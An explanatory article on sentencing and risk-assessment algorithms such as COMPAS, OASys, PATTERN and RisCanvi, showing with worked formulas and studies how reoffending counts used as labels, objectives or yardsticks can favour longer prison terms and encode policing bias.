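# How the success metric of a sentencing algorithm can reward longer incarceration

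## What sentencing algorithms do, and where a measure of success enters

A sentencing algorithm is a statistical tool that gives a court information about a person it has convicted, most often an estimate of how likely that person is to offend again. Courts and prison services in North America, Australia and several European countries use such tools. Anyone who builds, buys or defends one needs a measure of success, and the usual measure is low *recidivism*, which means that few of the people assessed go on to commit new crimes. Because nobody can observe every crime, agencies count those that reach official records, typically as new arrests, charges or convictions within a fixed follow-up period. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

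People in prison have few opportunities to be charged again, so the count of new charges can fall when courts lock up more people for longer, whether or not prison makes anyone less likely to offend. How much harm that does depends on what the tool is for and how its owners use the count.

### The decision and its purposes

Once guilt is settled, a judge or magistrate chooses a type of sentence (a fine, probation or prison) and usually its size, within limits set by legislation. Lawyers and philosophers commonly give four purposes for the choice. *Retribution* is punishment in proportion to the wrong. *Deterrence* discourages the offender and everyone else from crime through fear of punishment. *Rehabilitation* uses treatment, education or work to make the person less inclined to offend. *Incapacitation* prevents offences in the community by holding the person in custody.

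A reoffending count measures some of these purposes better than others. It does not measure retribution, since someone can receive a sentence far too harsh for the offence and never reoffend. It also misses the sentence's effect on other people, which is a large part of the case for deterrence. Rehabilitation and incapacitation both lower the count, but rehabilitation still has an effect after release, while incapacitation ends when the person leaves prison. If the follow-up period begins on the day of sentencing, a low count may reflect either.

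### The tools in use

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for factors associated with success or failure on parole (supervised release before the end of a prison term) and built a scoring tool from them. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025), sees close similarities between that approach and current tools. Developers take records of past defendants or prisoners, note who later reoffended, and fit weights to facts such as age, criminal history, housing and employment. Many use logistic regression, which adds the weighted facts into a total, z, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers then set cut-off points that sort people into levels such as low, medium and high. A score of 40 percent means that about 40 in 100 people with a similar profile had a new offence on record. It doesn't show whether a particular person will reoffend.

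The best-known American tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe, now equivant, created it in 1998 for planning rehabilitation. Courts later began using it in sentencing, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider its scores as long as the scores come with warnings about their limits. COMPAS also has a separate scale for bail decisions, in which a court chooses whether to hold or release someone awaiting trial.

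Pennsylvania has an instrument made specifically for sentencing. Lawmakers ordered it in 2010 to help curb a rising prison population by steering people who pose little threat towards other punishments. The state's sentencing commission approved a formula in 2019 by seven votes to two. Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019) reported critics' fear that it could expand the prison population instead. The instrument took effect on 1 July 2020. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists modest uses for it: evaluating relative risk, showing when a case needs a fuller investigation, and helping to identify candidates for an alternative sentence. The statute, in the version FindLaw gives as current in January 2025, goes a little further and has the court use the instrument to help determine the appropriate sentence within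 the legal limits.

The prison and probation services in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). Probation officers include its scores in the pre-sentence reports they write for judges, and staff continue to use the system through custody and supervision. They completed 476,474 assessments in the year to January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025). A successor called ARNS (Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths) is being introduced in stages, and UK Government's *Prisons and probation* page dates the national launch of its sentence-planning part to April 2026. Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), an information sheet for prisoners updated in February 2026, still describes OASys as the tool that both services use. The August 2026 contract notice in D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs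 & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026) describes the replacement as still to come, and the supplier's contract runs to August 2029.

Federal prison staff in the US use PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) after sentencing to sort people into four levels of recidivism risk. Recidivism here means any arrest, or a return to federal prison, within three years of release. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists version 1.3, in force since May 2022, as the latest. The risk level can affect time served, because eligible prisoners earn credits towards an earlier move out of prison, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the credits count.

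RisCanvi, in Catalonia, also assesses people who are already in prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes the system, which has been in use since 2009 and combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a risk level of low, medium or high. Prison staff use the level in evaluations that inform judicial decisions on parole and changes in the conditions of imprisonment. So neither PATTERN nor RisCanvi is strictly a sentencing tool, but both can affect how much of a sentence a person spends in prison.

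### Prediction and recommendation

All five of these tools are predictive. For a person with characteristics x, each estimates a single probability, P(Y = 1 | x), where Y = 1 means that a new offence appears in the records. A tool that recommends a sentence needs an estimate for each sentence a that the court could impose, P(Y = 1 | x, a), and a rule for choosing among them. The crudest rule is to choose the sentence with the lowest estimated probability.

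With a predictive tool, people choose the sentence. In England and Wales, according to Ugwudike, OASys supplies the score, the probation officer recommends a sentence to match the predicted risk, and the judge decides. In 2022, judges imposed immediate prison terms in 89 percent of the cases where pre-sentence reports proposed them. This suggests that the recommendation influences the judge, but it is little evidence of the score's influence, because an experienced officer can often guess what the judge would have done anyway.

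Missouri came closest to a working system that considers reoffending when recommending sentences. Its Sentencing Advisory Commission introduced recommended sentences in the mid-2000s under Michael Wolff, a judge of the state's Supreme Court. In *Missouri's Information-Based Discretionary Sentencing System*, Wolff lists what judges and lawyers received before sentencing, including the offender's risk status, a plan for managing the person in prison or in the community, and the commission's recommendation. In August 2010 the commission added the price of each option. The Irish Penal Reform Trust (2010) summarised the aim as helping courts find the sentences most likely to reduce recidivism at the least cost. For one man guilty of second-degree robbery, a commission bulletin listed a cost of $16,823 a year in prison and $1,354 a year on parole, next to a recidivism rate of 39.6 percent within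 two years of release for offenders like him.

Missouri's system had most of what an optimiser needs, including options, costs and a reoffending rate, but no formula searched for the sentence with the lowest rate. The recommendations drew on legal requirements and what the state's judges were already doing, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Judges express uncertainty about sentencing guidelines*. Judges could also ignore the figures, as Courthouse News noted. A 2012 amendment removed the commission's duty to publish recommended sentences, and by the time of the Missouri Sentencing Advisory Commission's *MOSAC User Guide* (2018), its online program supplied sentencing statistics.

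Systems that directly optimise sentences for low reoffending therefore seem to exist mainly in research. A court somewhere may use one without publicity, but none of the well-documented tools works that way. This makes the problem less alarming today, because a metric that rewards longer incarceration affects predictive tools less directly than it would affect a system that chose sentences by their reoffending figures.

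### Three jobs for one measure

The same reoffending count can do three different jobs, and arguments about these tools often slide from one to another.

The measure of success can be the *training label*, the recorded outcome that a prediction model learns to predict. For RisCanvi, the label is a return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Outsiders cannot always tell what the label is. Ugwudike gives reconviction, typically within two years of completing a sentence, as the outcome that risk factors are supposed to track, whereas Singh and Castillo write that COMPAS and OASys rely on re-arrests. Gaps in the chosen record carry over into what the model learns to predict.

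The count can also be the *objective*, the quantity that an algorithm is built to maximise or minimise. The algorithm then compares possible decisions and rates those with a lower count as better. A prediction model has a different objective, which is to minimise the error of its forecasts. That objective does not reward fewer recorded offences, and a model that correctly predicts many of them scores well.

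Finally, officials use the count as a *yardstick* for judging a tool or policy after the fact. One kind of yardstick measures how accurate the tool's predictions are. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN 1.3. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC is calculated from the recorded outcome, a tool can have a good AUC for predicting arrests but still rank people poorly on actual crimes.

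The other sort evaluates results. The title of a Missouri Courts press release, *Report shows Missouri's use of recommended sentences reduces recidivism rates, prison population*, credits the recommended sentences with two improvements. It is sensible to report both, because a fall in recidivism is more impressive when the prison population has also fallen. Such results also take time to arrive. GAO found that the Justice Department could not yet report recidivism rates under the 2018 law that created PATTERN, because too little time had passed since the law came into operation.

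### Two identical defendants

Suppose two defendants, A and B, are alike in every respect, including offence, record, age and prospects. The court puts A on probation and sends B to prison for three years. Officials then compare them on whether they receive a new charge within three years of sentencing. If 40 percent of people like A and B receive a new charge during three years of freedom, A has a 40 percent chance of one, while B, who is in prison for the whole period, has a chance close to zero. Prison appears far more successful on this measure, and it would appear just as successful if it had made B more dangerous, because the measure leaves out everything B does after release.

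If the count is an objective, the algorithm recommends three years for both A and B. If it is a yardstick, a county that switched from probation to three-year terms would report a steep fall in reoffending, and whoever introduced the switch would get the credit. If it is a training label, B is recorded as someone who did not reoffend, so the model gives people like A and B risk scores that are too low. Taken alone, that error does not favour prison in any simple way.

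B's three clean years have some value. If B would have burgled houses during that time, imprisoning B protected the people who live in them, and a court may properly give that weight. But the count leaves out B's lost liberty, and B's record would be just as clean if B would not have offended outside prison. If the algorithm has no other objective, nothing limits its sentences to three years or reserves prison for the people most likely to do harm.

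Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. In the familiar version, someone games the measure. The Ministry of Justice declined to release the OASys manual for this reason, saying that people who knew the criteria might shape their answers to get lower scores. With A and B, nobody has to game the measure, because a longer sentence is enough to improve the figure even though the official record is accurate.

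## What is counted as reoffending: arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison

A theft or an assault enters the reoffending figures only if several people act on it. Suppose someone on probation steals a bicycle. The owner may not report the theft. If she does, the police may not record it as a crime or may never identify the thief. An officer who catches the thief can make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning. After an arrest, the prosecutor may drop the case or the court may acquit, and a judge who convicts may impose a fine instead of prison. An agency can count arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison, and each measure usually captures fewer offences than the one before.

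*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes this path as a funnel with two entrances. Victims and witnesses report some crimes to the police, and the police discover others, such as drug possession and drunk driving, through their own patrols and checks. The number of recorded drug offences therefore depends a good deal on where officers look.

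If a person commits λ offences a year, the expected number of recorded events a year is

m = λ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₁ is the probability that the police learn of an offence, p₂ the probability that they attribute it to the right person, and so on through arrest, charge, conviction and prison, ending at whichever event the agency counts. The formula ignores mistaken arrests, which add events without an offence. Measured reoffending, m, falls when people offend less or when any of these probabilities drops, and nobody can tell from m alone which happened.

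Suppose two people, C and D, each commit two offences a year. The police learn of 25 percent of C's offences, because officers patrol C's neighbourhood heavily, and 10 percent of D's. For both, 40 percent of the known offences lead to an arrest, so each offence carries a 10 percent chance of arrest for C and a 4 percent chance for D. Over three years and six offences, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.90⁶, or 47 percent, for C and 1 − 0.96⁶, or 22 percent, for D. A model trained on arrests would rate people like C as more than twice as risky as people like D. Counting convictions would not correct this. If 60 percent of arrests end in conviction, the chance of at least one conviction is 31 percent for C and 14 percent for D, so C still looks more than twice as risky.

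### Definitions in use

According to the company guide to COMPAS, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), the tool predicts a new misdemeanor (a less serious crime) or felony (a more serious one) within two years of the assessment. When journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested COMPAS for racial bias in 2016, they counted arrests that were serious enough for fingerprinting and involved a charge and a filing. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for decisions before trial, has separate scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest. PATTERN counts any arrest, while RisCanvi counts only a return to prison under a new sentence, so someone who is arrested for shoplifting after release and fined is a recidivist under PATTERN but a success under RisCanvi.

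The choice of measure often depends on which records exist. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used arrests in a study of former state prisoners because arrest data gave the necessary offence details for all 30 states in the study. It could analyse returns to prison in only 23 of them.

Durose, Cooper and Snyder, in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, followed 404,638 people for five years after release. The share who failed depends heavily on the event:

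| Event within five years of release | Share of people released |
|---|---|
| Any arrest | 76.6% |
| Arrest for a public order offence | 58.0% |
| Return to prison for a new offence or a breach of supervision (23 states) | 55.1% |
| Arrest for a violent offence | 28.6% |
| Arrest for a probation or parole violation | 25.3% |

The failure rate of American prisons could be 77 percent or 29 percent for the same people over the same five years, depending on what counts as reoffending. In newer data, the Office of Justice Programs reports that 71 percent of the people released by 34 states in 2012 were arrested within five years, while 46 percent returned to prison.

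Some of these events involve no new crime. A *technical violation* is a breach of the conditions of probation or parole, such as missing a meeting with a probation officer. The return-to-prison figure includes people who went back for violations, and the figure for any arrest includes some too, because Durose and colleagues classify an arrest for a violation as a public order arrest. Removing violations would also remove some crimes. When police arrest a parolee for burglary, some local agencies record a burglary, some record a parole violation and others record both. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether a recorded violation was a missed appointment or a burglary.

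Better record-keeping can also raise the measured rate. Durose and colleagues compared the 2005 group with people released in 1994, using the 12 states in both studies. After they adjusted for age, sex, race and original offence, the share arrested within three years was 71.6 percent in the 2005 group and 66.9 percent in the 1994 group. Arrests for violence hardly differed, at 21.8 and 21.3 percent. Between the two studies, states had computerised many paper files, and police forces had begun reporting more minor offences, so some of the rise may have come from changes in the records. The researchers could not work out how much, and they advise against comparing the two published rates.

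### A definition written as code

Singh and Castillo had to turn RisCanvi's one-line definition of recidivism into a computer program, which meant deciding cases the definition leaves open. For each person released, the program checks every criminal case on file except those related to the sentence just finished. If a case ended in conviction, the program uses the date of the earliest crime in it dated after the release. If the person went into preventive detention, which usually means custody before trial, it uses the date of detention. The program counts the person as a recidivist if the earliest of these dates falls within five years of release.

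Because courts are slow, some people finish one sentence and then return to prison for a crime they committed before it began. Comparing dates avoids counting these returns as recidivism. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked random samples of the program's labels and explained its mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the two sides agreed. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39 percent of which were followed by recidivism. RisCanvi's current training data are about 17 times smaller, partly because staff have been labelling cases by hand.

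Under this rule, someone who is fined for a new crime is not counted as a recidivist, but someone in preventive detention can be counted before any verdict. The program skips cases tied to the earlier sentence, so it appears to leave out people who return to prison for breaking their release conditions. The American return-to-prison figures include them. Crimes committed in prison don't count either, because they predate the release. Singh and Castillo published a condensed version of the code, and the full program may treat some of these cases differently.

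### Label bias

Unrecorded offences have little effect on a ranking if they are missing at random. If every offender had the same one-in-five chance of arrest, a model trained on arrests would underestimate everyone's probability of reoffending but still rank people correctly. *Label bias* arises when the chance that an offence is recorded depends on who the offender is or where they live, as it did for C and D.

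Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can make a model worse under label bias. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise this person's score, which makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

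The general result is short. Let Y be true offending, Y′ the recorded proxy, X the facts already in the model and Z a fact that the developers might add. Write Ŷ_X for the best prediction of Y′ from X alone and Ŷ_XZ for the best prediction from both. The change in squared error on true offending when Z goes in is

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = G − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

G, which is never negative, is the amount by which Z improves the prediction of the proxy. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the fuller prediction rises and falls with true offending. If the two move in opposite directions on average, or are unrelated, adding Z increases the error. When Z is a single fact that enters the prediction linearly, the error increases whenever Z has opposite correlations with the proxy and with true offending among people with the same X. A positive covariance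 justifies adding Z only if it exceeds half of G.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models for predicting re-arrest, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The re-arrest data were real, but nobody had data on true offending, so the researchers simulated it. They varied ρ, the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and arrest history. The simple model was better at identifying future offenders when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was positive and large enough. The simulation shows that whether the county should leave location out of its risk scores depends on ρ. It can't settle the question, because the researchers chose the values of ρ and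 arrest records can't be used to check them.

The researchers ran a test against a measured outcome in health care, where hospitals have used predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. They used public data built to resemble real patient records to compare a model that included past costs and demographic facts with one that left them out. The model without them found more of the patients with serious needs, regardless of how many places were available.

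### How much unequal policing affects the scores

Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem for four existing scores: two from the Public Safety Assessment, Virginia's pretrial score, and a British scale for predicting reconviction. They randomly sampled 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, arrest records covering 1992 to 2012. They then matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime. The matched groups had nearly the same scores.

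Next they estimated the crimes missing from the records. For drug offences and drunk driving they used a national survey in which people report their own offences and arrests, and for most other crimes a national survey of victims. These surveys gave an arrest rate for each type of crime and each group by age, sex and race, from which they calculated

crimes = arrests / arrest rate

If a group had 50 arrests for drug use and an arrest rate of 2 percent, it would have committed about 2,500 offences, 2,450 of them unrecorded. The researchers randomly assigned the unrecorded crimes to people within each group, with higher odds for those who already had arrests for the same crime. Then they matched people again, using both recorded and simulated crimes. The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded those of matched White people, as a percentage of each score's range.

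| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap grows because, among the surveyed men who committed drug or drunk-driving offences, police had arrested a larger share of the Black men than of the White men. A White man with three drug arrests has therefore probably committed more drug offences than a Black man with three, but a comparison based on arrests treats them as equal.

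These increases persisted when Zilka and colleagues changed how many crimes they assigned to the people in the sample and how closely they tied those crimes to past arrests. The estimates for Hispanic people were much less stable. National arrest rates may also be a poor match for Harris County, and the researchers knew of no public data on how unrecorded crimes are divided among individuals. So the direction of the Black–White result is more credible than its exact size.

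Arrest records err in different directions for different crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found smaller racial differences, some in the opposite direction. They analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested a larger share of the White offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less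 serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with police.

Their data exclude unreported crimes. When they used regression to control for the circumstances of the crime, the direction of the racial difference also depended on which crimes they included. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger also found differences in both directions. Overall, incidents were less likely to end in arrest when the offender was Black, but when Black and White people offended together, the Black partner was more likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues describe that second difference as slight, whereas Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same study for a rate more than twice as high, so its size is unsettled.

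### Detection on probation and in prison

The sentence itself also changes the chance of detection, which matters for a metric that compares sentences. A person on probation meets an officer regularly, may have to take drug tests, and must obey rules that don't apply to other people. The extra rules create more ways to commit a violation, and the checks make violations more likely to be discovered. The Baker Institute's *Predicting Arrests, but Little Else* says that longer and more intense supervision makes people more likely to violate their conditions and end up in jail or prison.

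People in prison also assault each other, steal and use drugs. Prosecutors can charge them, but prison staff can deal with much of this through internal discipline, such as withdrawing privileges, which leaves no new arrest or conviction. How often such offences reach a court probably varies between prison systems. Statistics that start at release, such as those of Durose and colleagues, exclude offences committed in prison.

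Suppose again that A is on probation and B is in prison, that prison does nothing to reduce B's offending, and that each commits four offences in a year. If each of A's offences has a 15 percent chance of leading to a new charge and each of B's has a 1 percent chance, A has a 48 percent chance of at least one new charge and B has a 4 percent chance. The 15 and 1 percent figures are invented, but B's sentence will look better whenever B's offences are less likely than A's to lead to a charge, even though prison has prevented none of them.

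Counting technical violations widens the gap. If A misses several appointments and the court revokes probation, a return-to-custody measure counts that as a failure, while B has no appointments to miss. The same measure can favour a long prison term over a shorter one followed by parole. Someone who serves the whole sentence in prison may leave with no conditions to break, whereas someone released early can be sent back for failing a drug test. Part of any advantage for the longer term would then come from the lack of supervision after release.

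### Convictions and violent arrests as cleaner measures

Counting only convictions would remove some of these faults, though defenders of reoffending measures can argue that a narrower definition would remove most of them. Before a conviction, a court has examined the evidence. Singh and Castillo object to re-arrest labels partly for this reason, and partly because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A conviction measure excludes mistaken arrests, as long as the courts catch the mistake, and violations that involve no crime. It still misses offences that the police never learned of, which is why C and D stayed so far apart. It also depends on the choices of prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and juries. Convictions take time, so a crime committed within the follow-up period may not lead to one until after the period has ended.

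The case for counting only violent arrests is stronger. Police have much less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones. Fogliato and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that the racial make-up of violent offenders, as reported by victims, roughly matches that of the people arrested. Counting only violent arrests also excludes missed appointments and failed drug tests, so it should make community supervision look less bad compared with prison.

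Counting only violent arrests leaves out burglary, fraud and drug dealing. It also gives developers fewer cases to learn from, since only 28.6 percent of people in the 2005 group had a violent arrest within five years. Arrest rates vary widely between places and between types of violence, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores trained on arrests may severely underestimate reoffending by some groups, such as sex offenders. In the Harris County estimates, the violent-arrest score still differed by 4.7 points between Black and White people with similar estimated crimes.

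Cofone and Khern-am-nuai stress that people choose the outcome a model predicts, and that this choice is often not discussed. In theory, they write, a bail or parole decision depends on the risk that someone will commit a violent crime during the time they would otherwise have been locked up. COMPAS predicts a much broader outcome over a fixed two years. Its designers could have used arrests for violence, which are more meaningful but less common, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see this trade-off as unavoidable for designers.

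They also argue that fairness adjustments, which reduce differences between groups in a model's predictions, need not reduce public safety. They are right that an adjustment may make COMPAS worse at predicting re-arrest but leave it just as good at predicting crime, because re-arrest is only a proxy for crime. But they also claim that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased about reoffending should expect the adjustment not to make it less accurate about reoffending. This doesn't follow, because an adjustment helps only if it corrects the error that the records actually contain. It may well do so for drug offences. For robbery and assault, where police in the 16 states generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, the same adjustment could move the scores further from true offending.

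## How time in prison lowers the reoffending figure without changing behaviour

As with A and B, a follow-up period that began at sentencing would still favour prison even if every offence in the community led to a charge against the right person. A short formula gives the size of the advantage.

### The formula

Let r be the average number of recorded offences that a person commits per year at liberty, T the length of the follow-up period in years, and S the number of years the person serves in prison. If S is no longer than T, the person is free for T − S years, which is the *time at risk*. Divide this time into n equal intervals, each so short that two offences in one interval are very unlikely. The chance of a recorded offence in any one interval is about r(T − S)/n, so the chance of getting through all n without one is about

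(1 − r(T − S)/n)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches e^(−r(T − S)). The chance of at least one recorded offence is therefore

1 − e^(−r(T − S))

If r = 0.3, or three recorded offences in ten years of freedom, and T = 3, someone on probation is free for all three years and has a 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59 percent, chance of a recorded offence. The chance is 45 percent for someone who serves one year in prison, 26 percent for two years, and zero for three. Since r is 0.3 in every case, none of the fall comes from a change in behaviour.

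The formula assumes that everyone has the same rate, that the rate stays constant, that one offence makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that offences in prison never reach the record. Official data don't fit a constant rate. The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* tracks people in England and Wales who left custody or received a non-custodial sentence or caution in 2016/17. Of these, 29.4 percent reoffended within one year and 53.2 percent within seven. At a constant rate, the seven-year figure would have been 91 percent. Some people offend far more often than others (12 percent of the reoffenders committed 47 percent of the reoffences), and they tend to reoffend early, so those who have not yet reoffended in later years are a less active group. Some people also died, moved abroad or went back to prison, and the ministry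 did not adjust for that.

The overall figure still falls with longer sentences if people reoffend at different rates, because it is then an average of 1 − e^(−r(T − S)) across them, and every term in the average falls as S rises. The ministry's percentages can be used to illustrate the effect without the formula. In its data, 29.4 percent reoffended within one year, 38.6 percent within two and 43.7 percent within three. If prison only delayed this pattern, the three-year figure from sentencing would be 43.7 percent for no time in prison, 38.6 percent for one year, 29.4 percent for two and zero for three. The first year in prison would lower the figure by about 5 percentage points and the third by about 29, so the reward for adding another year grows as the sentence approaches the length of the follow-up period. These numbers are only illustrative, because many people in the data were never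 likely to go to prison.

### If prison makes people offend more

Now suppose that prison has a *criminogenic effect*, meaning that it increases offending after release. If each year served raises r by 20 percent, the rate after release is 0.3 × 1.2^S. Someone who serves two years leaves with a rate of 0.432 and has one year of the follow-up period left, so their chance of a recorded offence in that year is 1 − e^(−0.432), or 35 percent. The expected number of recorded offences in the ten years after sentencing is the new rate times the years at liberty, 0.3 × 1.2^S × (10 − S).

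| Years served | Reoffending within three years of sentencing, prison has no effect on r | The same, each year in prison raises r by 20% | Expected recorded offences within ten years of sentencing, each year in prison raises r by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 3.24 |
| 2 | 26% | 35% | 3.46 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 3.63 |

The three-year sentence has the best three-year reoffending figure of the four, but it leads to the most offences over ten years. The calculation ignores any later prison terms, and the 20 percent is invented. The next section covers studies of whether prison raises or lowers offending.

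Prison would have to increase offending very sharply to look worse than probation on the three-year figure. The figure depends only on the rate of offending multiplied by the time at risk, so prison must multiply the rate by more than T/(T − S), where T is the three-year follow-up period and S is the length of the sentence. That factor is 1.5 for a one-year sentence and 3 for a two-year sentence. A one-year sentence that made people offend 40 percent more often would therefore still count as an improvement on probation.

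The ten-year count has the same weakness at longer sentences. With the 20 percent effect, it rises until the sentence reaches about four and a half years, then falls to zero for a person who serves ten years.

### Why a long enough sentence always scores zero

The general result needs none of the assumptions about rates, so it holds whether prison reforms people, damages them or does nothing to them. If offences in prison don't count, the score depends only on offences committed at liberty during the follow-up period. When S is at least as long as T, the person is never at liberty during that period, so the score is zero.

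Zero is also the best possible score, and a programme of treatment or supervision in the community could equal it only by stopping all recorded offending. With a three-year follow-up period, sentences of three years, ten years and life all score zero.

Some offences in prison do reach the courts, but prisons deal with many others through internal discipline, which keeps them out of the record. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* reports 73,065 outcomes of prison disciplinary hearings for January to March 2026, and 1,639 punishments of extra days in custody. Some of the hearings concerned conduct that would not be a crime outside prison. If offences in prison reach the record at a rate of q a year, a sentence that fills the follow-up period of T years has a reoffending figure of 1 − e^(−qT) instead of zero. For q = 0.02 and T = 3 that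 is 6 percent, still far below the 59 percent for probation.

Researchers sometimes count from sentencing because they want to measure the full effect of a sentence, including the offences that custody prevents. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?*, used jumps in North Carolina's sentencing guidelines, where small differences between cases lead to quite different sentences. One year of incarceration reduced the likelihood of returning to prison within three years of sentencing by 44 percent, within five years by 29 percent and within eight years by 21 percent. The formula predicts this decline, since one year is a smaller part of a longer period.

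Under the formula, however, lost time at risk can lower a T-year figure by at most 1/T of its value, which is 33 percent over three years, 20 percent over five and 12.5 percent over eight. The measured falls are larger. Rose and Shem-Tov conclude that incarceration also reduces reoffending in other ways, which would explain the difference, although people on probation may also have gone to prison for breaking its rules. In an earlier draft, *Does Incarceration Increase Crime?* (2019), they found that one year of incarceration reduced the likelihood of a new assault offence within three years of conviction by 38 percent, a property offence by 24 percent and a drug offence by 20 percent. The property and drug reductions are below the 33 percent maximum, so lost time at risk could account for them without any change in behaviour.

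### Starting the clock at release

The obvious correction is to start the three years when the person leaves prison. Everyone then has three years in which they could reoffend, and the chance of a recorded offence depends only on the rate after release. If prison has no effect on r, the figure is 59 percent for every sentence. With the 20 percent effect, the ranking reverses and probation has the lowest figure, at 59 percent, compared with 66 percent for one year in prison, 73 percent for two and 79 percent for three.

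*Psychiatric hospital admission and later crime, mental health, and labor market outcomes* shows how the starting date can change a result in real data. When the researchers counted crimes from a patient's first contact with the hospital, they found that admission reduced crime. When they counted from discharge, they found no significant reduction with either of their two statistical methods, and one estimate was close to zero. They concluded that at least some of the reduction measured from first contact came from the time patients spent in hospital. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest effect after discharge remains possible.

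Many official measures start at release, including the American figures from Durose and colleagues and the definitions behind PATTERN and RisCanvi. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice follows people for 12 months from their release if they were in prison, from their conviction if they received a non-custodial sentence, or from their caution (*Guide to proven reoffending statistics*, 2026). An offence in that period counts if it leads to a conviction or caution within the same 12 months or a further six, which give the courts time to deal with the case. Breaches of court orders don't count.

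If A is on probation, B serves three years, and both start with r = 0.3, the ministry's measure gives A a 26 percent chance of reoffending in the year after conviction. B's figure for the year after release is also 26 percent if prison has no effect, but 40 percent with the 20 percent effect. This measure would therefore show the damage that the count from sentencing hides.

But it omits B's three years in custody. In the four years after sentencing, A would commit 1.2 recorded offences on average and B about 0.5, all of them after release. B's expected total would overtake A's after just over seven years. The 26 and 40 percent alone leave out the offences that custody prevented, and the three-year count from sentencing alone leaves out the harm after release.

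In a study for the ministry, *The impact of short custodial sentences, community orders and suspended sentence orders*, Eaton and Mews (2019) call the comparison like for like because both groups get a year in the community. But they warn that it leaves out the time prisoners spent in custody, when their risk of reoffending was much lower. They found that short prison terms led to a reoffending rate 4 percentage points higher than that of similar people given court orders. Because this finding covers only the year after release, it does not establish that the prison terms increased the total number of offences since sentencing.

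Some people also have less than a full year at risk after release, because the ministry can recall those who break their release conditions. LBC's *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding* reports 52,716 recalls in the year to June 2026. Most people who are recalled now spend 56 days in custody. If someone is recalled for missing appointments and spends 56 days of the follow-up year in custody, the chance of a recorded offence falls from 26 to 22 percent at r = 0.3, and the breach itself doesn't count as reoffending. When a recall follows a new crime, the crime still counts if it leads to a conviction in time.

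The Sentencing Council (2021), which writes the guidelines for judges in England and Wales, must by law consider how well different sentences prevent reoffending. It told respondents to a consultation that it saw practical benefits in following the ministry's definition but no clear objective reason to prefer it to others. One respondent, Nicky Padfield, called the definition "a pretty crazy measure" and argued that the council still had to say what it meant by an effective sentence.

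### People who are never released

A reoffending rate measured from release counts only people who have been released. Suppose a prison holds 100 people, 50 with an 80 percent chance of reoffending after release and 50 with a 20 percent chance. If it releases all of them, the expected reoffending rate is 50 percent. If it releases only the second group, the expected rate is 20 percent, although nobody's chance of reoffending has changed, because the calculation leaves out the 50 people still in prison.

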